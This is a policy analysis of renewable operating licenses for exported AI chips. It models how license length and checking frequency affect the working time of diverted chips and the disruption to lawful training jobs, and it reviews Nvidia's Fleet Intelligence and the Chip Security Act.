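A Commerce Department rule on advanced chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need an export license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA reports. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The department can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain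 preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The other change concerns chip rental, which has let Chinese companies use restricted processors remotely in data centers abroad. Suppliers now need an export license if they know that a data center in any country will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing speed, and TechCrunch equates the limit to about 750 H100 or H200 processors, according to The Vanguard USA. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use, are exempt.

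A chip can become unauthorized without being moved. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs a new authorization if it starts renting covered chips to a restricted customer, even if it installed the chips earlier. Under an operating-license scheme, the detection lag for such a chip would begin when the rental starts.

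The rule could shorten the lag because BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. Operators that already serve restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. But a data center that lies about its customers can also lie in these records, and the rule is too new to have produced any evidence of faster detection.

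### How many diverted chips nobody finds

The Atlantic Council estimates that 140,000 high-performance processors were smuggled into China in 2024, but gives neither a method nor a range. At an illustrative $25,000 each, they would have cost $3.5 billion, which fits the Council's description of "billions of dollars' worth". The alleged Super Micro-linked purchases, at $2.5 billion over two years, make a total of that size plausible but don't confirm it. The Atlantic Council also claims, again without giving a method, that half of the processors shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China. Both figures predate the November 2026 rule, so they don't measure current smuggling.

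Investigators recover only some of what they trace. In the $160 million case, the government seized just over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that were processors, it would be roughly a third of the goods involved. An operating license would matter most for the remaining chips, which the government can no longer seize.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because American investigators can most easily find schemes that involve American warehouses, suppliers or residents. By mid-November 2026, the United States had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. All four defendants in a Florida case lived in the United States, according to *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (US Department of Justice). *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged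 with Conspiring to Smuggle* (US Department of Justice) describes another case, in which three people allegedly sought chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand. Smugglers who bought chips from a reseller abroad and never dealt with an American company might go undetected.

Counting only discovered schemes makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose smugglers divert 100 chips, and investigators find 20 of them after an average of eight months. The other 80 are still undetected after three years. Anyone who studied only those 20 would report an average lag of eight months, although the lag for most of the 100 is more than three years. No source gives the real share that investigators find.

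Late announcements bias the dates in the other direction. Investigators may know about a scheme for months before they charge anyone, as they did with the $160 million network. For schemes they find, D may therefore be shorter than the public dates imply if the issuer has access to their information. If they never find a scheme, an issuer that renews automatically would have no reason to refuse renewal.

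## How long a diverted chip keeps working

A diverted chip runs through the detection lag (D), while the issuer is still renewing its license, and then through its residual life (R). In all, the holder gets

total use = D + R

Here, a diverted chip's working time is the number of days its license lets it run. A chip that spends some of those days in a crate does less computing.

The license's duration always affects R, but it affects D only if the issuer learns something new about the chip at renewal. Under automatic renewal, the issuer signs the next license without new evidence of where the chip is or who holds it, so a diverted chip's license can be renewed as easily as any other. Under checked renewal, the issuer signs only after getting new evidence, such as a location measurement or an inspection, so each renewal is a chance to catch the diversion.

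### The average residual life

When the issuer decides to refuse, R equals T + G minus the age of the chip's current license. A chip that renews as soon as its window opens replaces each license at age T − L. If the decision is equally likely to fall on any day, the license is (T − L)/2 days old on average, and

average R = T + G − (T − L)/2 = (T + L)/2 + G

R is longest, at T + G, when the issuer decides just after a renewal. For the 30-day license with a ten-day window and seven days of grace, R averages 27 days and ranges from 17 to 37. Without the window and the grace period, it would average 15 days.

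A longer window raises the average because the chip replaces its license while more time remains on it. If the issuer allows renewal at any time, so that L equals T, a cautious smuggler can renew every day and always have almost T + G left.

### Automatic renewal

With L and G set to zero for simplicity, a chip under automatic renewal runs for D + T/2 days on average. The table compares a 90-day license with a 7-day one. The 548-day (18-month) and 30-day lags are illustrative. The 200-day lag is close to the six or seven months between the first exports in the $160 million smuggling case and the earliest dated sign of an investigation.

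| Detection lag (D) | Total use, 90-day license | Total use, 7-day license | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 days | 593 days | 551.5 days | 7% |
| 200 days | 245 days | 203.5 days | 17% |
| 30 days | 75 days | 33.5 days | 55% |

The shorter license cuts a diverted chip's working time by 41.5 days in every row, which is half the difference between the two durations. This hardly matters when detection takes 18 months, because even a one-minute license would leave the holder with 548 days. An issuer could save as much time by keeping the 90-day license and acting six weeks sooner, which would also avoid about 48 extra renewals per chip each year.

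Six weeks can still be valuable if the holder has many chips. For a cluster of 10,000, the reduction in use is 415,000 chip-days, which could be enough for a substantial training run. But the issuer gets this reduction only for chips it eventually finds.

### Checked renewal

Now suppose that the issuer checks each chip when its license comes up for renewal, and that each check catches a diverted chip with probability p. If the diversion happens at a random point in the license period, the first check comes T/2 later on average. A diverted chip faces an average of 1/p checks before one catches it. It therefore passes 1/p − 1 checks and gains a full period each time:

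expected use = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Without a window or grace period, the chip fails its check on the day its license ends, so it gets no working time beyond the license term.

If each renewal check catches half of the remaining diverted chips, a diverted chip keeps working for 1.5 license terms on average, which is 135 days with a 90-day license and 10.5 days with a 7-day one. If each check catches only one in ten, the average is 9.5 terms, or 855 and 66.5 days. At any fixed detection rate, the 7-day license cuts the holder's use by 92% because the issuer checks more often. Even a weekly check that catches one diverted chip in ten allows less use than a quarterly check that catches half.

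This result depends on each check having an independent chance of catching the chip, but some ways of cheating work every time. If a smuggler has copied the chip's secret key or bribed the auditor, daily checks may catch no more than yearly ones. If, for example, a fifth of diverted chips can pass every check, a shorter license would help the issuer find the other four-fifths sooner but would not help it find that fifth.

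A smuggler may also know when the checks happen. Moving a chip the day after a check, rather than at a random time, raises its expected use by half a period, from T(1/p − 1/2) to T/p.

Finally, p may fall as renewals become more frequent. Suppose an issuer can afford to inspect each site only once a year, and an inspection always finds a diverted chip. With one-year licenses, inspectors visit every site before each renewal, and a chip diverted on a random date runs for about 183 days on average. With monthly licenses, they visit a randomly chosen twelfth of the sites before each renewal, and average use rises to about 350 days. A smuggler who moves chips just after a check gets about a year of use under either scheme. More frequent renewals help only if the issuer also does more checking, so the issuer needs a check that is cheap to repeat.

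### Measuring location from delays

One candidate is delay-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature, measures how long the exchange took, and calculates

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

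A chip can be at most 150 km from a landmark for each millisecond of round-trip time. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there receives its reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,500 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km.

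Under this method, a chip cannot appear closer than it is, but anyone can make it appear farther away by delaying its replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a deliberate slowdown would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. A congested network can have a similar effect. A slow reply does not establish where the chip is, and the issuer has to decide how many slow replies justify a refusal.

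A smuggler might place a computer near the landmark to answer on the chip's behalf, but the computer would need the chip's secret key. Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Someone with highly specialized tools might still extract it, and the computer's false replies would then pass every time.

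GPS would be a poor substitute, because its signals often fail to penetrate data center walls and are easy to fake. The landmarks needn't cost much. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates they would take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers at the institute also think the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. An issuer might not have to build its own servers, since a demonstration with H100s relied on ones rented from Google.

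These measurements are coarse. They may show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not that the company that bought it still has it. They also cannot detect a data center that rents its chips to a forbidden customer, because the chips do not move. For that kind of diversion, p is zero, so checking location more often does not help.

### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector can look for missing chips without counting every one. Suppose that 200 of a site's 10,000 chips are gone. The inspector picks 100 device IDs at random from the issuer's records and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 100 are present is

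(9,800/10,000) × (9,799/9,999) × … × (9,701/9,901) ≈ 0.13

The visit therefore has about an 87% chance of finding at least one gap. The chance would be 64% with a sample of 50 and about 95% with a sample of 150. The size of the site hardly matters. If 2% of the chips were missing at a site with 100,000 chips, a sample of 100 would still have an 87% chance of finding a gap. Small thefts are much harder to find. If only 20 chips out of 10,000 were missing, a sample of 100 would have an 18% chance.

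An issuer that finds a gap still does not know which licenses to refuse. On average, the sample would include only two of the 200 missing chips, and the other 198 could keep renewing until a full count identified them. The issuer could refuse renewals for the whole site in the meantime, but that would also stop the chips that are still there.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing. In the Super Micro-linked case, the defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. A stronger test would have each selected chip sign a random number while the inspector watches, which a dummy cannot do. This test still fails if the operator has time to bring the diverted chips back for the inspection. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because a site that expects auditors can move the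 evidence before they arrive.

Suppose inspectors visit every 91 days and each visit has an 87% chance of exposing the diversion, with a full count the same day. The average detection lag is then 91 × (1/0.87 − 1/2), or about 59 days. If licenses renew automatically between visits, a diverted chip works for an average of about 63 days with a 7-day license and 104 days with a 90-day one. Visiting every site four times a year would take far more staff than the one export-control officer BIS had in Southeast Asia in 2025.

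### Checking more often than renewing

The issuer can also check chips between renewals. Let C be the number of days between checks, and suppose that one check always falls on the renewal date. The first check after a diversion comes C/2 later on average, so the detection lag is C(1/p − 1/2). When a check finally catches the chip, its current license has an average of (T − C)/2 days left. Adding the two gives

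expected use = T/2 + C(1/p − 1)

The table gives the expected days of use with no window or grace period, assuming the issuer decides to refuse on the day of the failed check.

| License duration | Checked at renewal, p = 1/2 | Checked daily, p = 1/2 | Checked at renewal, p = 1/10 | Checked daily, p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 135 | 46 | 855 | 54 |
| 30 days | 45 | 16 | 285 | 24 |
| 7 days | 10.5 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 12.5 |

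Daily checks help most when each check is unreliable. If each check has a one-in-ten chance of catching a diverted chip, checking daily instead of only at renewal reduces expected use under the 90-day license from 855 days to 54. That is less than the 66.5 days expected under a weekly license checked only at renewal. If every check is certain to catch a diverted chip, daily checks make no difference. Expected use is half the license term (T/2) either way, because the issuer cannot recall a license it has already signed.

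Frequent license renewals don't stop a diverted chip quickly if the issuer rarely checks chips. If the issuer renews licenses daily but checks chips only every 90 days, a diverted chip with a 50% chance of passing each check runs for about 135 days on average.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia already offers data centers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs a small program on each server that sends data on temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The program also collects signed measurements from the chips, which another Nvidia service compares with expected values to confirm that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Nvidia says these checks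 run daily or on demand.

The signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Customers can monitor the older Hopper chips but cannot confirm their identity this way. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the models in the $160 million smuggling case.

Nvidia has published less about how the tool establishes location. In late 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also reports that the system uses delays. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes location groups, called compute zones, that the operator assigns to each machine by hand. An operator hiding a diversion could assign a false zone.

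Nvidia announced the requirement for overseas cloud providers, along with its site checks, on 30 November 2026. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialize in AI computing, Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It is meant to verify which chips these companies have, and where, during Commerce Department audits. The Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data center processors, according to CBS News. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how an audit would verify location, TecnoAndroid reports. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

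Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service, not a licensing system. Nvidia says the software cannot change a chip's configuration or operation. The user guide describes tokens that expire and that an operator can revoke, but these only enroll servers in the service.

A future issuer could still use the results as evidence for checked renewal. It would have to treat missing reports as failed checks, since an operator could otherwise hide a diverted chip by uninstalling the program. The daily schedule would make C one day for the newer chips, but p is unknown. Nvidia has published no test of how often the tool detects a moved chip.

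### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported chips. It was still not law on 3 December 2026, although the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time that day (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

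Lawmakers circulated revised language in November, Lau and colleagues report, so the final text may differ from earlier drafts. Representative Bill Huizenga offered one detailed draft in June as an amendment to the House defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. Like the House committee's March version, it would accept on-site audits, company statements or location checks.

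The draft calls for "periodic" audits and statements but sets no interval, so the Commerce Department would in effect choose C. The department could also require different mechanisms in different regions, depending on the risk of diversion. It could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. An issuer would need this record to match device IDs to owners, and Rehman objects that keeping it is optional.

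The detection lag also depends on whether companies must report failed checks to BIS. Without that duty, a chip could fail repeatedly without BIS finding out. The House committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, requires a rule obliging companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. In Huizenga's June draft, the rule "may include" such a requirement. Both versions allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. If that time were 14 days, for illustration, a dishonest operator could use all of it and add two weeks to D.

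The June draft does not provide for operating licenses, so it includes neither automatic nor checked renewal. It says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables or limits a chip outside an approved area. An operating license would also hinder a chip's functionality when it expired. The clause doesn't prohibit licensing, and the draft leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. But a regulator that wanted to require licenses would need authority from another source, such as the bill that Foster has announced.

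Industry has resisted even the milder requirements. In 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two industry groups, called the tracking provisions "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer. Nvidia argued that its chips should not have kill switches because hackers could exploit those switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

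### What a buyer would pay

The expected running time limits how much a diverted chip is worth. A buyer who can rent an equivalent chip has no reason to pay more for a smuggled one than the rent for the same period:

maximum value = hourly rental price × 24 × expected days of use

A rental price normally includes electricity, cooling and space, so the buyer should then subtract those costs. Rental prices differ between chips and change quickly, so the figures below use an illustrative $2 an hour, or $48 a day, before subtracting those costs. They also assume that the buyer gets the chip on the day of diversion and runs it continuously.

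| Scheme | Expected use | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal, 548-day lag, 90-day license | 593 days | $28,500 |
| Automatic renewal, 548-day lag, 7-day license | 551.5 days | $26,500 |
| Automatic renewal, 30-day lag, 7-day license | 33.5 days | $1,600 |
| Daily checks with p = 1/10, 30-day license | 24 days | $1,150 |

AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, or at most $37,500 per chip, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At $48 a day, a chip would have to run for about 781 days to earn back $37,500, which is longer than in any row of the table.

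Buyers would also have to allow for the risk of an early cutoff. Suppose that a buyer hopes to use a chip for three years on 36 monthly licenses of 30 days each. If every renewal were certain, the chip would be worth up to about $51,800. If the issuer has a 5% chance of refusing each renewal, the expected running time is

30 × (1 − 0.95<sup>36</sup>) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 505 days

and the maximum value falls to about $24,300. With a 20% chance of refusal, the chip lasts 150 days on average and is worth about $7,200. A buyer who dislikes risk would offer less, since one chip in five would stop after the first month.

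A smuggler could try to keep the price up by taking on the risk that a renewal fails. If a front company can still obtain renewals, the smuggler could charge the buyer monthly instead of selling the chip outright. The buyer would then lose little when a renewal failed, but the smuggler would have to maintain the deception for as long as the payments continued.

The rental limit also applies only if the buyer can rent. Export rules now restrict how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centers abroad, and a company that has rented all it is allowed might pay well above the market rate for a smuggled chip. The relevant price for that company is that of its next-best source of computing power, which may be another smuggler.

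The value of a diverted chip does not always depend on how long it keeps working. A developer might need 10,000 chips for a single 60-day training run and have little use for them afterward. If the chips received 90-day calendar licenses the day before they were diverted and arrived within three weeks, the developer could finish the run even if the issuer discovered the diversion on the first day.

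## What frequent renewal costs and how it stops legitimate work

Short licenses require more renewals, and each renewal can go wrong for a lawful owner. One chip may fail to get its new license, the issuer may break down and leave every chip without one, or a chip may run out of the permanent memory it needs to accept new licenses. A longer license helps with all three problems, though the first two often have better remedies.

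### When one chip fails to renew

A failed renewal does the most damage in a large training job, because the chips constantly exchange results and must all work at once. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster of 504 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI accelerators), explains that one failed GPU can interrupt the whole job. A chip with an expired license would have the same effect.

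Suppose that a job uses n chips and each chip renews every T days. Let q be the chance that a renewal fails and nobody fixes it before the chip stops. If the failures are independent,

expected stops per year = n × q × 365 ÷ T

With no licensing scheme in operation, q has no measured value. The table uses 10,000 chips and two illustrative values.

| Renewal interval | Renewals per year | Stops per year, q = 1 in 1,000,000 | Stops per year, q = 1 in 10,000 |
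|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,650,000 | 3.65 | 365 |
| 7 days | 521,000 | 0.52 | 52 |
| 30 days | 122,000 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 90 days | 41,000 | 0.04 | 4 |

At the lower failure rate, a job on daily licenses stops about once every 100 days, and a job on 30-day licenses stops about once every eight years. If chips renew as soon as their window opens, they renew every T − L days, and jobs stop slightly more often. With a 30-day license and a ten-day window, a job stops 0.18 times a year instead of 0.12.

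The failure rate q matters as much as the duration. Reducing q from one in 10,000 to one in a million prevents as many stops as replacing daily licenses with 100-day ones, without giving a thief extra time.

### Comparison with hardware failures

Large training jobs already stop often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, a 10,000-GPU job at the same rate would have about 2.9 interruptions a day, or 1,050 a year. Renewing each GPU's license daily, with a failure rate of one in a million, would add 3.65 interruptions a year, or about 0.3%. License failures would become as common as the existing interruptions only if about one renewal in 3,500 failed permanently.

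Interruptions were more frequent when Meta trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which would be about 4.7 a day on 10,000 GPUs. Only three required significant manual work, and automated systems handled the rest.

At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Scaling up the rate from the smaller job would give one every 50 minutes, so they expect the failure rate to grow faster than the cluster. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of this size would have its first failure in less than half an hour. License failures also add up across chips. With 100,000 chips, daily renewal and q at one in a million, the job would have 36.5 license stops a year, against about 29,000 other failures.

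### Retries, checkpoints and spare chips

Automatic retries can make q very small. A chip with a 12-hour renewal window could try every four hours. If each attempt fails 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three will fail one time in a million.

Retries do not help if the cause persists. *Licensing Issues*, NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for its licensed software, lists the error "Insufficient count for the requested feature", which suggests the customer has too few licenses. Someone has to correct an error like this, and a short window may not leave enough time. If a 12-hour window opens at 6 p.m. on Friday and the license has no grace period, the chip stops at 6 a.m. on Saturday. With a three-day window, it would run until Monday evening.

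When a chip does stop, the job loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. It also loses the time needed to find the problem and restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that failures with clear error messages take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Suppose a 10,000-chip job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs ten minutes to diagnose the problem and restart. On average, each stop then loses 15 minutes of work and ten minutes of downtime, or about 4,200 chip-hours in total. At 3.65 stops a year, the job loses 0.017% of its computing time, worth about $30,000 at the illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

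Better software reduces the loss further. ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every training step and slows the job by less than 0.9%. It also keeps spare machines running and tested, so that one can quickly replace a failed machine. Under a licensing scheme, each spare would need its own valid license.

Salpekar and colleagues divide a training job among groups of thousands of GPUs, so that a failure stops only one group. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, their method reduced the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The method would also limit the damage from one expired license, but it would not help if the licenses in every group expired together.

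A license stop can also disrupt work less than a hardware failure because the operator knows when it will happen. *TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes planned interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance, from sudden crashes. If a chip has failed to renew and its license has six hours left, the stop counts as planned, since the operator can save a checkpoint and replace the chip before then.

These savings depend on the chip reporting the problem clearly. In Petrie's 2024 design, an unlicensed chip returns an error message. If it instead slowed to 1% of its normal speed, as in the RAND scheme, thousands of other chips could be left waiting for it. Meta's engineers found that chips that slow down without failing are hard to detect, so a complete stop may be better than a slowdown for a training job.

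### When the issuer fails

While the issuer's servers are down, no chip can renew, even by retrying. How many chips stop depends on how much time their licenses have left.

Suppose that every chip renews as soon as its window opens and that the fleet's renewal dates are evenly spread. When the outage begins, a chip about to renew has L + G days left before its hard stop, and one that has just renewed has T + G. The others are evenly distributed between these limits. If the outage lasts X days, the chips with less than X days left stop, so

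share of chips stopped = (X − L − G) ÷ (T − L)

A negative result means no chips stop, and a result above 1 means all of them do. The table applies the formula to an illustrative four-day outage. It also gives the average residual life of a diverted chip, (T + L)/2 + G.

| License | Outage buffer (L + G) | Chips stopped by a four-day outage | Average residual life |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 day, L = 0.5, G = 0 | 12 hours | 100% | 18 hours |
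| T = 7 days, L = 2, G = 1 | 3 days | 20% | 5.5 days |
| T = 7 days, L = 5, G = 0 | 5 days | 0% | 6 days |
| T = 30 days, L = 10, G = 7 | 17 days | 0% | 27 days |
| T = 90 days, L = 1, G = 0 | 1 day | 3.4% | 45.5 days |

A long license protects owners poorly against outages if its renewal window is short. The 90-day license in the table allows renewal only on its last day, so a four-day outage stops 3.4% of the chips. The same outage stops no chips on the weekly license with a five-day window. That license also cuts off a diverted chip about 40 days sooner on average, but its holders must renew every two days.

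The license duration limits the size of the outage buffer that protects the fleet. A chip cannot renew before it has received its current license, so L must be shorter than T. Without a grace period, a one-day license therefore has a buffer of less than 24 hours. A grace period can extend the buffer, but it gives a diverted chip the same extra time.

The outage buffer is also the shortest residual life of a diverted chip that renews as soon as it can, because the chip runs for the same time whether the issuer has broken down or refused it. An issuer that wants lawful chips to keep running through a ten-day outage must accept that a diverted chip will run for at least ten days after a refusal. The same delay gives an owner refused by mistake at least ten days to appeal.

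An outage that stops 20% of the chips can also stop all the work. For example, an operator might have 10,000 chips on the weekly license with a three-day buffer. If the chips all do separate jobs, they lose about 1,000 chip-days during the fourth day of the outage. If they all work on one training job, the first chip to stop halts the job, and they lose up to 10,000 chip-days. Restarting with the remaining chips would not help for long, because another license would run out about every 43 seconds. The operator could restart with only the 8,000 chips that have the latest hard stops, but would have to guess how long the outage will last.

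### Staggered expiry dates

The formula assumes that expiry dates are staggered. If a new data center switches on thousands of chips in one day, they will all renew together. The issuer can prevent this by slightly varying the length of the chips' first licenses.

An outage stops the same number of chips on average whether or not their renewals are staggered. Under the weekly license with a three-day buffer, a four-day outage stops 20% of a staggered fleet. If all the chips renewed together, the outage would have a 20% chance of stopping all of them and would otherwise stop none. For a fleet that does many small jobs, staggering replaces a small chance of a complete shutdown with a limited, predictable loss.

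Staggering expiry dates makes a single large training job more likely to be interrupted. Any outage longer than the buffer is then certain to stop some of the chips and halt the job, whereas with a shared expiry date the job would have an 80% chance of avoiding the four-day outage. An issuer could therefore give all the chips in one training cluster the same expiry date and use different dates for different clusters. The issuer would need to know which chips work together, and the operator would have to report any changes.

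Staggering also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose a faulty update makes the issuer's software produce licenses the chips reject. With staggered 90-day licenses and a one-day window, about 1% of chips would try to renew each day, so engineers could correct the software before most chips needed a new license. With daily licenses, every chip would need a valid replacement within a day.

Licenses that expire simultaneously could also strain the power supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that tens of thousands of GPUs starting or stopping together can change a data center's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. An operator who knows the expiry time can shut the job down gradually beforehand.

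A long outage undoes the staggering of renewals. After four days without service, 80% of the chips on the weekly license with a two-day window are due for renewal, and they all apply as soon as the servers return. Unless the issuer varies the length of the new licenses, these chips will keep renewing together.

### The work of signing and delivering licenses

More frequent renewals also mean more work for the issuer. In a calculation for his 2025 design, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security circuits each, and two licenses per circuit per day. The issuer would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. One license per circuit every 30 days would reduce this to about 390. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

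At data centers without an internet connection, staff have to carry the licenses in. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many data centers have intermittent or no outside access, and that some are disconnected on purpose for security. With daily licenses and no stored spares, staff would have to bring in new files every day, compared with about 18 times a year under the 30-day license with its ten-day window.

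In Petrie's 2025 design, the chips also have to send out random numbers for the issuer to sign. He estimates about 10 kB of outgoing data and acknowledges that operators of disconnected sites may worry about secrets leaking with it. If that figure is per chip, 10,000 chips on daily licenses would send 100 MB a day. With monthly licenses, they would send that amount once a month, which would be easier for security staff to inspect.

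### Running out of permanent memory

In Petrie's 2024 design, each license uses up one of the chip's spare fuses, so a chip with 100 fuses needs licenses that average at least 18 days over a five-year life. A chip with ten would need licenses of about six months.

Restarts use fuses too, because the chip loses its current license whenever it loses power. At the interruption rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a server would have about four failures in five years. Not all of them would use up a license. *Leto* (2026) cites production reports in which restarting the software on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. But maintenance adds restarts. If a chip lost power four times for repairs and once a quarter for upgrades over five years, it would use 24 of its 100 fuses on restarts, and its licenses would have to last 24 days on average. Calendar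 licenses that the chip replaces ten days early would have to last 34 days.

A new chip can have more memory. Petrie estimates 2,000 fuses for daily licenses over five years, which leaves about 170 for restarts, or 35 a year. Each security circuit needs its own 2,000 fuses, so a chip with 10,000 such circuits would need 20 million. His main 2025 design avoids the problem because its random numbers require no permanent record.

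Petrie prefers monthly licenses for a different reason in another variant, a circuit that uses no cryptography. The circuit shares a secret of 10,000 random bits with the issuer, and each license must contain 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the circuit. Anyone who reads the licenses gradually learns the secret. Petrie allows for 100 licenses over five years, which covers monthly renewals and some restarts. After that many, an attacker knows at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge a license, which takes about a year at one guess per second. Daily licenses could reveal the whole secret in 200 days in the worst case. A longer secret would solve this but require more memory.

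The memory limit is therefore a strong reason for longer licenses on chips already in use, but a weak one for new designs.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, published the company's case against disabling mechanisms on 5 August 2025, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It says good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut down a system. Reber compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages, and in which researchers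 found serious flaws.

Reber mainly objects to mechanisms that work remotely and without the user's knowledge, and an operating license need not do either. The Clipper comparison is also imperfect, because someone who stole the issuer's signing key could forge licenses but could not use it to read a customer's data. His point about a single point of failure still applies, since every chip depends on the issuer.

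Nvidia already sells a product that depends on a license in a similar way. If a virtual machine running its Virtual GPU Software has no license 24 hours after starting, CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, stops working, according to the company's documentation. In an older version, performance begins to fall after 20 minutes, according to an Nvidia guide. So Nvidia accepts licensing that disables computation in at least some products. But this control is in software, which Nvidia can correct with an update, and customers can run the license server themselves. Reber objects to a permanent control in the hardware that the user cannot remove.

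To avoid the single point of failure, Petrie proposes having several independent parties sign licenses and using different keys for different batches of chips. Suppose each of three signers is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a license needs all three signatures, renewal fails 3% of the time, or about 11 days a year. If any two are enough, it fails 0.03% of the time, or less than three hours a year, and a thief would still have to steal two keys instead of one.

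A longer license would address only part of Nvidia's objection. Hackers who take the issuer offline for a day can stop every chip on a daily license with a 12-hour outage buffer, but they would have to keep it offline for more than two weeks if the buffer were 17 days. If they destroyed every copy of the signing keys, a longer license would only delay the shutdown. It also wouldn't fix a flaw in the chip's license circuits, which Petrie admits could block legitimate use.

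Nvidia has since become more willing to accept tracking. Infobae reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls the company's openness to government export limits a notable shift. Neither amounts to accepting a mechanism that can disable a chip.

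### China's suspicion of remote disabling

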